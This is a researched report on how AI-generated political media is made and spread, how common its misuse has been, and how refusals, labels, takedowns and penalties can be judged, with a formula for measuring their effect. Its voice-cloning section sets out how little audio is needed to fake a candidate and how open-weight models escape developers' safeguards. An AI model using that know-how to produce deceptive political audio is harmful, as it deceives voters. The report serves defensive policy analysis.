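# Which interventions reduce the political misuse of AI-generated media

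## How synthetic political media is made and reaches voters

Synthetic political media is image, audio or video about politics made or altered with artificial intelligence. Much of it is openly synthetic, such as a candidate's speech dubbed into a second language or a satirical cartoon of a minister, but some is made to deceive. Political misuse means using synthetic media to deceive voters, impersonate political actors, suppress votes or run covert influence campaigns. Since 2023, AI companies, app makers, social platforms, messaging services and governments have tried to limit this misuse.

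People call nearly all synthetic political media "deepfakes", which causes confusion. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 72 fact-checkers, officials, political consultants, influencers and others in Taiwan and India. It notes that journalists and researchers apply the term to images of people made without consent, to any believable AI depiction, to any use of AI to represent a person, and to everything generative AI produces. It is more useful to reserve "deepfake" for an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that could pass as a true record of a real person or event. A soft fake is openly artificial political media that promotes or mocks someone. A cheapfake misleads without any AI, by cutting, mislabelling or reusing real footage, so a service that looks only for AI content will miss it.

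A deepfake passes from its maker to voters through a chain of services called the generative media stack. A model developer trains the AI model and sets its built-in limits. An app or host makes the model available to users. A public platform such as Facebook, X or YouTube, or a messaging service such as WhatsApp, carries the result to an audience. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, uses a slightly different scheme in *From Principles to Practices* (2024). It divides participants into builders, creators and distributors, and splits distributors into those that mostly publish their own material and those that mostly host other people's. The stack leaves out the creator because it covers only the layers where an operator could intervene. It is harder to determine whether a given layer is a chokepoint, meaning that much misuse must pass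 through it and its operator can stop that misuse in time.

Two days before a vote, someone could clone a candidate's voice and make a twenty-second recording in which the candidate seems to tell supporters that polling has moved to the following week. Criminals already use voice cloning. *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) reported an FBI warning about it ahead of the US midterms.

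### Making the clip

Makers of synthetic media use a generative model, a program that produces new text, images, sound or video. In training, the developer feeds the program an enormous collection of examples, and an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until the output resembles the examples. After that the weights stay fixed. They hold everything that training put into the model, and they fit in an ordinary computer file. The user supplies a prompt, which is a written instruction, sometimes with a picture or recording attached, and the computer calculates the output from the prompt and the weights.

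*ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a small voice-cloning model that the San Francisco company Zyphra trained on 6.1 million hours of speech. To fake a candidate's voice, a person needs a script and a short recording of the candidate, which any rally or interview provides. A separate network reduces the recording to 192 numbers that represent the voice. The main model uses the script and these numbers to predict the speech in slices of one fifteenth of a second. It predicts ten codes for each slice, each from a list of 4,096. One code mostly carries the content of the speech, and the other nine add acoustic detail. A decoder turns the codes into a sound wave. On a phone, the first sound comes out in under a second.

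No one trained the model on this particular candidate, so a developer cannot protect a politician simply by keeping that politician's voice out of the training data. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a study of the risks of synthetic voices, traces this ability to earlier systems, one of which already needed only a few seconds of audio. *X-Voice* (2026) presents a more recent, openly released model that can speak 30 languages in a cloned voice and needs no transcript of the sample, so the fake candidate could address a minority community in a language the real one has never learned.

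### Who runs the model

With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's servers. People use the model through the developer's own website or app, or through another company's product that connects to it by an API (application programming interface), which lets software send requests and receive results automatically. One model can therefore supply hundreds of apps. A small firm can sell access under its own name and at its own price, and its customers may never learn whose model made their clips. Fraudsters can use an API too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance-scam network, very likely in Cambodia, that used the company's API to automate part of its conversations with victims on the messaging app Telegram.

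An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Zyphra published the weights of its voice model, along with the code to run and train it. The smallest version that met the company's quality thresholds takes up 0.66 gigabytes. Another version runs in a web browser and generates speech in real time on a Pixel 9 phone or a MacBook Air. Users give up little quality. Clark and colleagues compared their model with closed systems in German, English, Spanish and Chinese. On clean recordings, its clones scored 83.1 out of 100 for likeness to the original speaker, against 82.9 for ElevenLabs v4, a commercial voice system. Speech-recognition software got about 2.6% of its words wrong, against 2.1% for ElevenLabs. On rougher samples, like those someone might take from a crowded rally, the gap widened to 5.0% against 3.0%.

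Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot see users' prompts, close their accounts or recall the copies. Users can also modify what they download. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) started with a model that generates video and sound from a written description but doesn't let the user choose whose voice speaks. Adding one small layer and training the result for a comparatively short time enabled it to clone voices. In a test of 674 pairings of speaker and text, an enhanced version matched the original voices more closely than five strong cloning systems did. A developer that leaves voice cloning out of an open release therefore can't ensure that other people's versions will lack it. Open weights can also lead to substitution, in which blocked misuse reappears through another tool, format or channel, because someone refused by a closed service can download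 a model instead.

Many people use open-weight models without installing them, through a host, which is a service that stores models or runs them for others. A host that runs a model can see much more of how it is used than one that only stores it. Hugging Face, the model-sharing site where Zyphra posted its files, can log a download but can't tell from it what the downloader later makes at home. A voice-cloning app that runs the model on its own machines receives every script and voice sample.

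One company can operate at several of these layers. ElevenLabs trains voice models and sells the app that runs them. Google trains models and owns YouTube, while Meta releases the Llama models and owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

### Prompts without destinations

If the maker of the polling-day clip uses a closed model, the developer receives the script, the sample recording and the account details, and generates the audio on its own servers. It does not see where the file goes next. Ben Nimmo and Michael Flossman, OpenAI investigators quoted by CyberScoop, place the typical hostile user in an "intermediate phase", with email and social media accounts already set up but the finished posts not yet published. The developer therefore sees the operation early, but only part of it. In the Cambodian case, OpenAI worked mainly from what the scammers had typed and could not verify the sums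 they claimed to be making.

The developer sees even less when the maker splits the work between tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions an operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. OpenAI could read the prompts, but the video was made elsewhere. When a request arrives through an API, the developer may know only which app forwarded it, not which of the app's customers made it. The wording of a request can also be ambiguous. A campaign might have a good reason to announce in its candidate's cloned voice that a storm has postponed the vote, and its script would look much like one written to deceive voters.

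Within those limits, a developer can set up its model, or a filter around it, to refuse requests that break its rules, so the clip is never made. Some developers return a safer substitute instead. In its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI says that it now produces cartoon-style pictures rather than photorealistic ones when users ask for scenes of election interference or for images that may discourage voting. The developer or app can also close the account of someone whose requests reveal misuse.

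A provenance mark is machine-readable evidence of a file's origin. The developer's system adds it as signed metadata or as an invisible watermark in the picture or sound. OpenAI adds both kinds to the images it generates, and its *Advancing content provenance* mentions an audio watermark in Voice Engine, its voice model. Unlike a refusal, a mark has no effect until someone later checks the file for it.

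A company whose app runs a model can apply all of these measures to its own customers, even if the model is open-weight and its developer can no longer intervene. Some of these companies have written policies for elections. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, lists ElevenLabs, the French model developer Mistral and the social app Snap among the smaller ones.

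### Posts without prompts

When the maker uploads the clip to a public platform, the company running the platform has the clip, the account that posted it, the time, and a record of views and shares. Its staff could notice, for instance, that forty new accounts had posted the same recording within an hour. They do not see the prompt. They also do not know which tool made the clip, or whether AI was involved, unless a provenance mark is still attached and the platform's software reads it. According to Bernard, Meta identifies AI-made posts through C2PA, an industry standard for signed metadata.

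Matching AI-generated material to the posts where it appears takes deliberate work. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that asked for short comments and cartoons about American electricity prices and tariffs. Investigators then found the same material on X, posted by accounts that were probably inauthentic. They could do this because anyone can search posts on X.

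Platforms mainly respond to media they distrust by labeling it or removing it. An AI label tells users that an item is AI-generated or AI-altered but leaves it in place. Platforms can also demote an item, a milder step than removal that shows it to fewer people. The person depicted can sometimes request removal, and Google's *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* describes a way for candidates to ask YouTube to take down AI imagery of their likeness.

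### Encrypted chats

The maker may instead send the clip as a voice note to a few large WhatsApp groups, whose members forward it to others. WhatsApp has about three billion users and protects personal chats with end-to-end encryption. WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption* explains that the sender's phone locks each message before sending it, and only the recipient has the key that opens it. The company's servers carry a scrambled file that WhatsApp says neither it nor Meta, its owner, can read, and WhatsApp doesn't see the prompt used to make the clip either.

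WhatsApp says it still knows a group's name, description, picture and member numbers. It can detect an account that sends a thousand messages a minute, and once it has identified a case of abuse, it can see who is messaging whom. When someone reports another user, WhatsApp also receives the offending message and the five before it, because the recipient's phone already holds readable copies, according to DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site. Gizmodo's *WhatsApp moderators can read your messages* (2021), drawing on reporting by ProPublica, reported that at least 1,000 contract moderators review these reports.

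Meta says it cannot read WhatsApp chats, but Texas disputes this in a lawsuit covered by Ars Technica's *Texas AG sues Meta over claims that WhatsApp doesn't provide end-to-end encryption* (2026). Private messages are also not always encrypted. Instagram dropped its optional encryption for direct messages on 8 May 2026, and Meta can now access the images, videos and voice notes in them, according to Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back*.

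An operator that cannot read messages can still add friction, a design limit that slows sharing whatever the content, such as a cap on how many chats a user can forward a message to at once. Users can also send suspect items to a tipline, a number or chatbot that takes them for checking. Like the report button, a tipline relies on the copy that the recipient can already open.

### The state

Governments, courts and election authorities do not run these services, so they see only what is public, what citizens and candidates bring to them, and what they can compel companies to hand over. WhatsApp, for example, receives legal orders for information about who has messaged whom. These authorities can also demand that a service remove an item, which is called a takedown order. Because the operator has to carry out the order, a clip is far easier to remove from YouTube than from an encrypted chat,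 where the operator cannot find it by its content.

A penalty is a fine or other legal punishment for the person who makes or spreads the item. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a US Senate bill that OpenAI supports, would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates for use in election activity. Penalties can in principle apply to someone who ran a downloaded model at home and sent the result through an encrypted app. But investigators would first have to identify that person from whatever copy a recipient gave them, without a developer's logs or a platform's record of the upload.

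## What counts as political misuse, and how common it has been

Anyone judging whether a refusal, a label or a fine reduced political misuse must first decide which clips count as misuse. Some clips are easy to classify. During India's 2024 general election, an AI-generated video with a cloned voice showed the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi taking the oath as prime minister while people were still voting. *India's Experiments With AI in the 2024 Elections* (Gupta and Mathews, 2024) describes it as an attempt to persuade voters that he had already won. Many other clips are harder to classify, and estimates of how common misuse has been depend heavily on which of them are counted.

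Whether a clip counts as political misuse nearly always depends on whether it misleads viewers about what a politician said or did, whether an event happened, how to vote or who is speaking to them. A clip is not misuse merely because it uses AI or a politician dislikes it.

Cheapfakes can mislead voters as badly as AI-generated media. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, reported on mislabelled footage, viewed 43,000 times, in which Mallikarjun Kharge, the president of India's Congress party, seemed to say that his party would hand Hindus' wealth to Muslims. Van Damme (2025) reports in *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, written for the civil society alliance CIVICUS, that people in Namibia used cheapfakes to question whether Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah, now the president, was fit for office as a woman. These cases fall outside the definition because they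 involve no synthetic media, and neither a model's refusals nor a watermark could have helped against them. Evaluations of an intervention should still track cheapfakes, because voters are no better off if cheapfakes rise by as much as AI fakes fall.

### Sorting the rest

Daepp and colleagues sort AI depictions of candidates by whether the maker hides the use of AI and whether the depiction flatters or attacks.

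| | AI use is obvious | AI use is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Flatters** | Soft fake: a clone of a candidate's voice singing a song | Auth fake: a speech dubbed into another language with the candidate's approval |
| **Attacks** | Deep roast: a TikTok filter that turned users into an angry, scolding presidential candidate in Taiwan | Deepfake: a speech altered to include controversial remarks |

Reserving "deepfake" for hidden attacks is too narrow for judging misuse, though it does separate malicious fakes from memes. In 2024, manipulated videos showed the Bollywood actors Ranveer Singh and Aamir Khan criticising Prime Minister Narendra Modi and endorsing Congress. Each clip did both, and the endorsement was as false as the criticism. Deep roasts raise the same questions as soft fakes, since both are openly artificial.

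Disclosed campaign use is outside the definition. Modi's party, the BJP, used an AI tool to translate his speeches for regions where people don't speak Hindi, and the Congress politician Shashi Tharoor let his own AI avatar interview him at a literature festival. Authorised fakes are harder to classify. BJP volunteers in Rajasthan received WhatsApp videos that used voice cloning and lip matching to show a party leader greeting each of them by name. The party had authorised the message, so the videos didn't mislead volunteers about its views. At worst, volunteers believed that the leader had recorded a greeting just for them. A disclosure rule might reasonably cover such videos, but it would be odd to count them alongside a message giving a false polling date.

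### Dead leaders, mockery and denials

In the 2024 campaign, parties in Tamil Nadu used AI-generated videos in which two dead former chief ministers of the state, M. Karunanidhi and his rival J. Jayalalithaa, supported current candidates. Karunanidhi had died in 2018, and his son now led his party. In January 2024, a politician from Indonesia's Golkar party posted a video in which Suharto, the dictator who had ruled through the party and died in 2008, urged people to vote for its candidates.

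Few voters could have mistaken these for recordings of living politicians campaigning. Gupta and Mathews treat the Tamil Nadu videos as neither beneficial nor harmful, and object mainly that they exploit a likeness without consent and play on voters' loyalty. The clips present endorsements that the dead never gave and can't correct, even if a party considers itself the natural heir to its founder's image. Misuse is best judged by how a video is presented. An openly artificial Karunanidhi is a soft fake, however tasteless. The same video becomes misuse if someone passes it off as an old recording, and a caption that makes its origin clear on X may be lost after a few forwards on WhatsApp.

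Mockery is usually easier to classify, as with two obviously fake videos of Narendra Modi. One was an AI video of him dancing to the rapper Lil Yachty's song "Poland". When it went viral, Modi joked that AI seemed to be improving his dancing. In the other, the Congress party put his face on a singer in a music video and labelled him a thief.

The ads that the group Citizens for Sanity posted about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas in 2026, are much closer to the line between satire and misuse. PolitiFact counted six over several days. In one, a lifelike Talarico announces that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist" while a woman hurries three children past him. The scene is plainly a joke, but the face and voice are convincing and the candidate is real, so a person scrolling past ten seconds of the ad may believe Talarico said those words. Without a notice that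 stays on screen, an ad like this counts as misuse.

A politician can also deceive voters by falsely claiming that real media was made with AI. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake the crowd that met her plane in Detroit. Thousands of people were there, and reporters and attendees filmed them. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron had named this tactic the liar's dividend in 2019. Once people know that anyone can fake a video, a politician caught on a real one can say it is fake. Van Damme quotes their warning that the dividend "flows, perversely, in proportion to success in educating the public".

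Trump's claim isn't political misuse, because no one made any synthetic media, so the companies between a model and its audience had no fake to stop. It does count as a drawback when judging interventions, especially campaigns that teach voters to distrust what they see. A related tactic is misuse because it involves making fakes. An Indian AI expert said politicians had asked him for fake videos of their own candidates, which they could later use to discredit genuine damaging footage, but he refused.

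### What makers and fact-checkers described

Daepp and colleagues spent 64 hours interviewing people in Taiwan around its January 2024 election and in India just after its vote that June. In both places, the fact-checkers, journalists and officials they interviewed had expected AI to bring deceptive attacks on candidates. They saw some, but few compared with everything else. The technology reporter Nilesh Christopher said people in India were using AI for voter outreach and political memes.

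Indian makers of AI-generated media mostly wanted to persuade, and they could do so without hiding their use of AI. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, described making an image of a candidate deliberately cartoonish so that viewers would know it was artificial. People who liked the story didn't care whether the image was real. Being open about the AI also protected makers. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs a synthetic media company, started adding a visible watermark after a deepfake of an actress caused a national scandal. Several founders of AI companies said they turned down unethical requests because they feared the law, and influencers worried about the value of accounts they had spent years building.

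In Taiwan, the concern was the volume of AI-generated content. Accounts used generative AI to reword the same message in different ways, so that a coordinated campaign looked like many people agreeing independently. Researchers call this AIPasta, after "copypasta", the older practice of pasting identical text everywhere. A burst of these messages followed a government alert that mistranslated a satellite launch as a missile. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, compared the effect to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a website with so much traffic that real visitors can't get through. YouTube videos with AI-generated news anchors also multiplied just before the vote.

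No single item in such a flood has to be false, so a definition of misuse needs to include covert influence campaigns. Investigators have to judge these campaigns by the network of accounts and its hidden sponsor, because a single clip may be unobjectionable on its own.

Daepp and colleagues think the word "deepfake" misleads because it makes people expect, and prepare for, a convincing lie about a candidate. Taiwanese groups trained the public to spot AI fakes, Indian media outlets formed coalitions with dedicated deepfake units, and organisations in both places built or bought detectors. A detector flags a harmless deepfake of a candidate singing but is little help against a thousand differently worded posts that make a fringe view look popular.

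The interviews are better evidence of what people did with AI than of how often they did it. The researchers did not interview any makers in Taiwan, and in India the people who agreed to talk about their work, often under their own names, were probably not the ones making smears. Fear of legal trouble and concern for their reputation may well restrain known influencers, but Daepp and colleagues think these do little to deter foreign operators and anonymous troll groups.

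### Counting in private chats

WhatsApp can't scan its users' chats for fakes, so researchers have had to get data from the users. Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard collected data from about 500 mobile internet users in the northern Indian state of Uttar Pradesh and examined 1,858 viral messages. Gupta and Mathews report that about 1% of these, or some 19 messages, contained AI-generated content.

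*Generative AI and Political Discourse*, an earlier draft of this work by Garimella, reports fewer than a dozen AI-made items among the 2,000 or so that WhatsApp had marked "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023, or under 0.6%. Those items came from a collection of over a million pieces of content, gathered from about 400 volunteers and more than 1,000 WhatsApp groups, but Garimella checked only the 2,000 for AI, so the percentage applies only to them. This count and the later one are not independent confirmations, since they come from the same line of research, with similar volunteers in the same state.

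The items he did find included images that purported to show a new railway station in the temple city of Ayodhya and a lip-synced video of a muscular Hindu monk expressing hatred of Muslims. Others were inspirational or erotic.

The 1% figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of AI in Indian election messaging. Garimella collected the data half a year before voting began, at least according to the draft. The volunteers were a convenience sample, and people in groups that share smears have good reason not to donate those messages. The study looked only at viral items, so it would miss a clip sent to a few village groups on the last night before voting. Garimella also identified AI by manual inspection, which works best when a picture looks wrong. He found mainly images and videos, and acknowledged that AI-written text is hard to recognise.

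Counts of political misuse are most likely to miss fake audio. According to an account published by the World Economic Forum (2024), India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which checked suspect clips that the public sent to a WhatsApp tipline, found fewer deepfakes than videos with synthetic soundtracks laid over them. Genuine footage of a speech with a cloned voice over it lacks the visual flaws, such as distorted fingers, that can reveal a generated video. Context reported that most of the clips people sent to the tipline were cheapfakes, meaning media altered by simple means.

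AI-generated media also made up a small share of what fact-checkers examined. In India, Google's Project Shakti checked election content and found that 2% of the stories it reviewed involved deepfakes or other AI-generated material. Van Damme reports that Meta put AI at under 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms in 2024, and that no other platform published a comparable account. These figures cover only what fact-checkers chose to examine. They don't measure how many people saw each item, and they leave out fakes that no one reported or that fact-checkers could not prove were AI-generated.

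### Counting on public platforms

Researchers can measure prevalence better where posts are public. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) gathered 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, around the vote on the 28th. They trained a detector on more than five million real and synthetic images and ran it on every post. It flagged 5.9% of the posts as AI-generated, with rates of 7.9% on X, 3.3% on Reddit and 2.2% on Bluesky.

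The reliability of the 5.9% figure depends on the detector's errors. On a hand-checked set of images from the same platforms, the detector correctly classified 99.2% of the real images and 77.9% of the fakes. If the true share of AI images is *p*, it should therefore flag 0.779*p* + 0.008(1 − *p*) of all images. Setting this equal to 5.9% gives a true share of about 6.6%, which supports Livernoche and colleagues' description of their figures as conservative overall. On Bluesky, however, the same calculation gives about 1.8%, slightly below the reported figure, because wrongly flagged real images would make up over a third of all flagged images there. The correction is rough because the error rate for real images is based on about eight mistakes among 1,057 images.

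Across all three platforms, 9.2% of images from right-leaning accounts were AI-generated, against 3.9% from left-leaning ones. Much of the difference arises because left-leaning accounts were concentrated on Bluesky, where AI-generated images were less common regardless of leaning. On X alone, the shares were 9.7% for right-leaning accounts and 6.5% for left-leaning ones.

The study applies "deepfake" to any AI image, including simple logo edits. A second AI model sorted the flagged posts by their apparent message and classed 49.4% as benign or non-political. The rest included defamatory, conspiratorial and hateful posts, many of which may have been openly artificial cartoons. AI images made up 7.9% of the posts from X but drew 0.5% of the views, and the politically harmful ones drew 0.1%. A small category of realistic fabrications that mimicked news photographs came closest to misuse, and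 these got more views than any other political category except benign satire. Six months later, 13.8% of the AI posts on X had disappeared, compared with 13.0% of the others, so there is no sign that anyone was singling out AI posts for removal.

The sample contained little or no audio or video, no private messages, and nothing from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. The researchers also left out X accounts with fewer than 100 followers, which reduced spam but could have removed new accounts set up for the election.

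Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 91,452 misleading posts on X and found that the AI-generated ones came from smaller accounts but were more likely to go viral. This seems to conflict with the Canadian result, but the difference probably comes from how the posts were sampled. Drolsbach and Pröllochs included only posts already identified as misleading, and people seldom flag a post that nobody has seen. Livernoche and colleagues included everything that matched their election keywords, including thousands of AI images that got almost no attention. A typical AI image can get little attention while a convincing false one spreads unusually widely, and there are hints of the same pattern among the Canadian fabrications.

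### Counting incidents

Another approach is to collect known cases worldwide. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, recorded 215 incidents in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024, according to Van Damme's summary. Four in five of those countries had at least one incident, and India and the United States had 30 each.

The panel judged 38% of the incidents involving national parties and candidates to be beneficial, such as voter outreach, so Van Damme is wrong to introduce all 215 incidents as deepfake disinformation. A separate review of 78 election deepfakes likewise found that half involved no intent to deceive. Van Damme's report also gives two different totals, 215 in one place and about 251 in another. The original source was unknown in 46% of the panel's cases, which shows how hard these items are to trace. Foreign actors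 were behind 20% of cases, all of which were judged harmful.

An incident list mostly records what journalists noticed. The panel suggests thin press coverage and low internet use as reasons why some countries had few incidents or none. The list also gives every case the same weight, whether ten people saw it or ten million. A low total is therefore much better evidence that highly visible public fakes were rare than that fake voice notes were rare in languages no international newsroom follows.

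In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) conclude from the evidence on 2024 that people had overestimated generative AI's influence on election results, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. They are probably right about 2024, but researchers disagree about why misuse was rare, and the reason matters a great deal for choosing interventions. An earlier paper by Simon, Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that demand limits misinformation, so a larger supply changes little. Daepp and colleagues attribute the rarity of misuse to its legal and reputational consequences. Van Damme thinks the alarm itself may have helped by pushing platforms, governments and civil society groups to prepare.

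The year 2024 is not a safe guide to later years either. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, wrote that AI amplified disinformation in 2025 more than ever before. One case was a viral image showing Rahul Gandhi beside a woman whom posts called a drug lord's daughter. Alt News showed that the image was synthetic by generating a similar one from the old photograph it was based on.

### The 2026 midterms

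By then American campaigns were using AI routinely. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) collected text and images from the websites, X accounts and emails of candidates on a list of 12,977 who ran for US office between 2023 and 2025. Detectable AI content rose significantly over the period, and challengers produced more of it than incumbents. Campaigns often did not disclose it, and state laws on AI in elections made no measurable difference overall. The researchers found websites for 8,171 of the candidates and X accounts for only 4,246, and they did not analyse video or audio. Their measure also counts uses that don't mislead voters about anything important, such as a policy page drafted by a chatbot.

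AI use in paid advertising grew much faster. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political ads, counts ads that campaigns generated or enhanced with AI. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (May 2026) reported 33 such ads, with $19.7 million spent on them. By 4 September the group had found 164, with just under $80 million spent (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). In October the count reached 220 ads and at least $137 million, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). That was roughly 2% of the cycle's total ad spending, which had passed $7 billion by the end of the month (Wesleyan Media Project, *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races*, 2026).

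After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a final figure from the journalism institute Poynter, with groups affiliated with the Republican Party behind 90% of the ads. The total was supposedly more than 3,000 times what campaigns had spent in 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $62,000 at most. A total that small more likely reflects incomplete counting than actual spending.

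Some of the growth since May may also come from better searching. The Wesleyan team finds AI ads through news reports, the ads' own disclaimers and its coders' viewing, and takes estimates of spending on each ad from the tracking firm AdImpact. It says its count is certainly too low, since no federal rule requires a disclaimer and subtle uses of AI can go unnoticed. Of the ads it had found by September, 69% carried no AI disclaimer. The true share without one is probably higher, because ads with disclaimers are the easiest to find.

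These totals cannot be used to measure misuse. They count ads with AI-generated backgrounds, such as a sunset, which need no intervention, together with ads that contain lifelike fakes of opponents. They also cover only paid ads on television, streaming services or online. They would miss a phone call that used a candidate's cloned voice, which is the kind of fraud the FBI warned about before the vote. They would also miss a voice note that one voter forwarded to another.

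## How to judge whether an intervention reduced misuse

Even a complete count of deceptive fakes would not show whether a refusal, a label or a fine had reduced them. The count might fall because an election had ended, or stay level because everyone refused by one company had moved to another. An evaluator needs to know how much of the misuse an operator could have acted on, how much of that it stopped in time, and what the people it stopped did next.

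### The chokepoint formula

How well a layer of the generative media stack works as a chokepoint depends on four quantities, each normally between 0 and 1:

- *c* is the share of misuse that passes through the layer.
- *d* is the share of that misuse that the operator recognises and acts on.
- *t* is the share of the exposure to those items that the action prevents.
- *s* is the share of the prevented exposure that returns by another route.

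Multiplying them, with *s* subtracted from 1, gives the overall fall in misuse:

Reduction = *c* × *d* × *t* × (1 − *s*)

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 60% of deceptive clips come from one developer's model and that the developer refuses half of the requests behind them. A refusal comes before anyone has seen the clip, so *t* is 1. If 80% of the refused users get an equivalent clip elsewhere, the reduction is 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.2, or 6%. Now suppose that 80% of misuse passes through a public platform, which detects 40% of it and removes each item after half the views it would otherwise get. If 30% of the prevented exposure returns through other accounts or services, the reduction is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 11%.

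In this example, refusing every bad request would raise the developer's reduction only to 12%, whereas cutting substitution from 0.8 to 0.4 would raise it to 18%. But substitution depends on what other developers and hosts offer, which one company can't control. If the developer and the platform both acted, and the platform's shares stayed the same for the remaining fakes, the total reduction would be 1 − 0.94 × 0.888, or about 17%.

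An evaluator should weight all four shares by the number of people who see each item, because a few items can draw most of the attention. In a study of 2.6 million Facebook posts from news and entertainment pages, the top 1% of English-language posts drew 58% of the likes, shares and comments, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research* (2025). A platform could therefore catch 99 of every 100 fakes and still miss most of the exposure if the remaining one was the most widely seen.

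Weighting also affects the substitution rate, *s*. If everyone a developer refuses switches to cheapfakes that get half as many views, *s* is 0.5 when weighted by views. The rate can exceed 1 if a ban makes people curious about the banned item.

The formula applies only loosely to some interventions. An AI label leaves the item in place, so *t* has to count the viewings in which the label kept someone from believing a falsehood. Penalties work mainly by deterring people before there is any item to recognise. The formula also leaves out the harm an intervention can do, such as removing satire by mistake or strengthening the liar's dividend, and an evaluator has to weigh that separately.

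### How quickly removal loses its value

A refusal prevents all of a clip's exposure, but a removal prevents only the views still to come. If those halve every *h* hours, removal after *T* hours prevents this share of them:

*t* = 2^(−*T*/*h*)

If views have a half-life of six hours, removal after three hours prevents 71% of them. Removal after 24 hours, or four half-lives, prevents 6%, and removal after 36 hours prevents under 2%.

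Half-lives differ widely between platforms. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) cites estimates of 24 minutes for Twitter, 105 minutes for Facebook, 20 hours for Instagram and 8.8 days for YouTube. By the halving rule, removal after a day would prevent about 92% of a YouTube video's views, 44% on Instagram and almost none on Facebook or Twitter. These estimates are rough. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) used Twitter's own view counts and found a median half-life of about 80 minutes, more than three times the 24-minute estimate, but it also found that about 95% of tweets got no significant number of views after 24 hours.

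The rule fits some real data well. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) studied Facebook posts by American news publishers and influencers around the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. In normal times, posts gained 90% of their engagement within 30 hours, which implies a half-life of about nine hours if engagement halves steadily. Posts that disappeared did so after a median of 21 hours. Under the rule, removal at 21 hours would prevent 20% of engagement. The researchers estimated 21% by predicting each removed post's engagement separately. The match is partly luck, since the posts were removed at many different times.

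In the later Facebook study, by contrast, a typical post took three hours to get half its engagement, but posts had collected only 83.5% of it after 48 hours. If the remaining engagement had kept halving every three hours, they would have collected more than 99.9%. When attention has such a long tail, the rule understates the value of late removal. Schneider and Rizoiu model the tail with a power law, under which interest fades ever more slowly, but *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* (2020) found that view counts over several days did not fit one.

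Removal also prevents the posts that an item would have prompted. In Schneider and Rizoiu's model, each harmful post directly prompts *n* further harmful posts, so one post leads to a total of 1/(1 − *n*), counting itself. For tweets with the hashtag #climatescam, *n* was typically 0.75, which gives four posts in all. Removing each post after 24 hours lowers *n* to about 0.65 and the total to about 2.8, so the model predicts a 29% reduction in harm, even though the half-life was under eight minutes. For #americafirst, where posts prompted fewer others, it predicts 13%. Both predictions depend on the platform removing every harmful reply and copy after the same delay, which is optimistic for a fake that people keep re-uploading.

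Platforms often report an average removal time, which is a poor guide to exposure. Suppose a platform removes half of its fakes after one hour and the other half after 47 hours, and each fake's hourly views halve every six hours. Removing them on this schedule prevents 45% of views, nearly all from the fakes removed after one hour. A calculation based on the 24-hour average would give only 6%.

The relevant delay in removing an item starts when someone posts it, not when someone complains about it. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the reports that platforms file under EU law to estimate how long illegal content stayed up in 2024. The expected delay ranged from about six days on TikTok to 286 days on YouTube. For defamation, probably the category closest to a false clip of a politician, it was five days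 on TikTok and 36 on YouTube. Yet the platforms reported median response times under 24 hours after being notified. Most of the delay therefore seems to come before anyone flags the item, and a legal deadline for answering complaints cannot shorten that part.

Elections make the timing harder, because only views before the polls close can affect the vote. Suppose someone posts a clip 12 hours before the polls close, and the rate at which it gets views halves every six hours. Three quarters of its views would come before the polls close. Removing it after six hours would prevent half of all its views, but only a third of the views that could affect the vote.

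### Outputs and effects

Companies often report how many requests they refused, items they labelled or posts they removed. These numbers measure outputs, meaning what the company did. An intervention's effect is the difference between how much misuse reached people and how much would have reached them without it.

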